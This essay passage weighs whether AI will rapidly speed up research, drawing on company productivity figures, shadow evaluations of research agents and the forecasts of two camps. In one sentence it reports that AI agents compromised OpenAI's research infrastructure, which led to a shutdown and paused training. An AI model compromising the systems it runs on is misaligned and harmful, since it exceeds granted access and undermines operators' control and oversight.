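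The multiples fall from eight to four to two as the measures get closer to actual progress. The measures cover different periods, so they can't be compared exactly, but we would expect this order if AI speeds up some steps much more than others. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and its staff have more ideas than they can pursue. OpenAI reports a record number of experiments per researcher, but it also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to grow as fast as its measures of activity.

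Safety problems have also slowed work inside these companies. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The computing power devoted to models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week, but researchers shifted work to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that safety problems limit speed, but this delay lasted weeks, while the delays they describe in hospitals and courts last decades.

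The fourth premise is therefore false for AI research. It may still hold for much of biology, because a better model can speed up that field only after it reaches biologists or someone builds laboratories for it. Favaro and Clark expect systems that can automate AI research to have skills that transfer to other sciences. That would give biologists more capable tools, but their experiments would still take time.

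### Can agents do research on their own?

Capability forecasters can also reply that the uptake of today's assistants is weak evidence of how quickly scientists would adopt systems that work alone. A scientist has to learn what a chatbot is good for and how to check its output, but a system that could do everything a good colleague does would take over most of that learning. The AI Futures Project thinks AI is already easy to fit into existing work because it resembles a person in some ways, so a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal.

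If such systems were close, light use of chatbots in 2026 would be almost irrelevant to the pace of science in 2030. How close they are depends partly on what agents can do now. Published tests of agents on AI research mostly use tasks with a score that a computer can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question of an unpublished paper and asked researchers who had written the paper to review the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

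They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt. The other looked for a way to detect when the tables given to a model no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using Claude, and further credit for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and also reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to those the reviewers themselves had started with. But they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the experiments were badly chosen and did not support the conclusions.

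The logs show where the work went wrong. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours on the basis of small tests, then spent the remaining days writing a paper to argue that no such detector could work. Both agents had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and used less than half of their model budgets.

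Twelve of the study's coauthors predicted beforehand how likely an agent's paper was to earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of eleven expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, and most of the failures recurred. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

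The earlier test could not include Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a newer and broader test, reached a similar result. It had nine leading agents each work on 15 open problems supplied by ten scientists, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. The agents averaged about 14 hours per problem, and none of their 135 submissions met all three of the benchmark's conditions.

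Agents have had papers accepted, but under easier conditions. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to automate a whole machine learning paper. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper accepted at an experimental conference that required first authors to be AI systems.

Agents do far better when a clear score measures their progress. In one Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

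Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It took 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher was about to go off course, and had models suggest the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the company's best model five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the researcher chose well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42% of the time, assuming the 20% applies to it.

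The main disagreement is over how much this kind of judgement matters. Favaro and Clark argue that most AI progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely from flashes of insight. They say agents already do this scaling and fixing well. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research. If Favaro and Clark are right, agents could greatly accelerate AI research and still fail every shadow evaluation. The same agents might help a biologist much less if the experiments don't produce a score within an hour.

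OpenAI's figures suggest that people still steer much of the work there. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But agents still often need help or fail on shorter tasks. In the six months to July, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen reports that by November agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

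These tests support the institutional side's doubts about an imminent explosion in AI research, but not its claim that people and organisations set the pace, because the agents were held back by their own poor judgement. A conference with no rules against AI papers would still have had good reason to reject these two. If better models fix the problem, the tests will have shown a temporary capability limit, which is broadly consistent with a capability-driven forecast.

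### Where do the two camps' predictions differ?

The joint article grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both thought that AI might match expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

They disagree more about what comes afterwards.

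| Question | AI 2027 team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What do high benchmark scores mean? | Some are important evidence that automated AI research is near | They show little about how easily AI can do the real job |
| When will AI become reliable at everyday tasks? | Plausibly within 5 years, probably within 10 | Probably much later |
| Where will "strong AGI" come from? | From AI companies, once AI automates AI research | From long feedback between AI systems and the real world |
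| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Capabilities grow very rapidly | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold progress back |

None of these questions is about how many scientists use a chatbot. Almost all the data on uptake come from years for which institutional accounts and capability-driven forecasts predicted roughly the same thing, so even a perfect survey would do little to show which is right.

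Both camps predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science", which already looks wrong. A year after they wrote this, AI had settled several famous mathematical problems. Whether that counts depends on whether mathematics is a science and how much help the models had, but the prediction is hard to defend in full. The error counts somewhat more against Narayanan and Kapoor, because the AI 2027 team had agreed with the passage "only barely". But the prediction was about capabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to be slow even when capabilities advance quickly.

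In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what AI would be like by 2026, and the results favour institutional accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record is limited evidence, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that social effects are hard to predict from capabilities.

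### Could either side turn out to be wrong?

Critics can fairly object that the institutional account seems to fit any rate of adoption. It predicts slow diffusion, so slow adoption by scientists supports it, but fast adoption can be classed as only deployment and so doesn't count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their thesis may seem "almost tautological" and call it a very weak claim. They also say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it.

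A result supports an account only if the opposite result would have counted against it. In the invented example, the probability of shallow use was 0.8 under the institutional account, which left 0.2 for deep use. The probability of deep use under capability-driven forecasts was 0.4. If scientists had turned out to use AI deeply, the probability of the institutional account would therefore have fallen from 50% to 33% (0.2 / 0.6). If the account fits deep and shallow use equally well, the surveys don't support it.

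Narayanan and Kapoor already distinguished deployment from diffusion in their original essay, so the distinction isn't an excuse they invented after seeing the data. But they haven't said what share of research work AI would have to take over, or by when, for diffusion to count as fast.

They have made some riskier claims. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and that people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In the joint article, they also accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if "strong AGI" is developed and deployed within a decade.

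Capability-driven forecasts can be just as hard to test. Amodei's 5 to 10 years for biology start only once "powerful AI" exists, and people will disagree about when that is. Until then, a lack of progress in biology can't count against his forecast. The AI 2027 team gives dates, but it pushed its medians for strong AGI back by two to four years between April and November 2025, then later brought some of its forecasts forward. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but it also means that a missed date rarely refutes the underlying view.

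Some forecasts from people at the AI companies have firm dates. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. If this doesn't happen, it will prove little on its own, because his forecast leaves up to a 40% chance that it won't.

Other observations would be more informative.

| Observation | Which view it would count against |
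|---|---|
| Within three years, ordinary universities hand most of their desk research to agents, with few changes to staffing or rules | Institutional account |
| New drugs reach patients several times faster without any reform of clinical trials | Institutional account |
| Agents pass repeated shadow evaluations and are free to use, but scientists still delegate little to them for years | Capability-driven forecasts |
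| An AI company fully automates its own research, but its models improve no faster than before | Capability-driven forecasts |

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. The results should help show whether scientists who delegate little to AI are ignoring capable tools or sensibly avoiding weak ones.

Evidence from inside an AI company may come sooner. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds and its models then improve no faster than they did in 2026, the capability-driven forecasts will have been wrong even in a setting where adoption should have been easiest.
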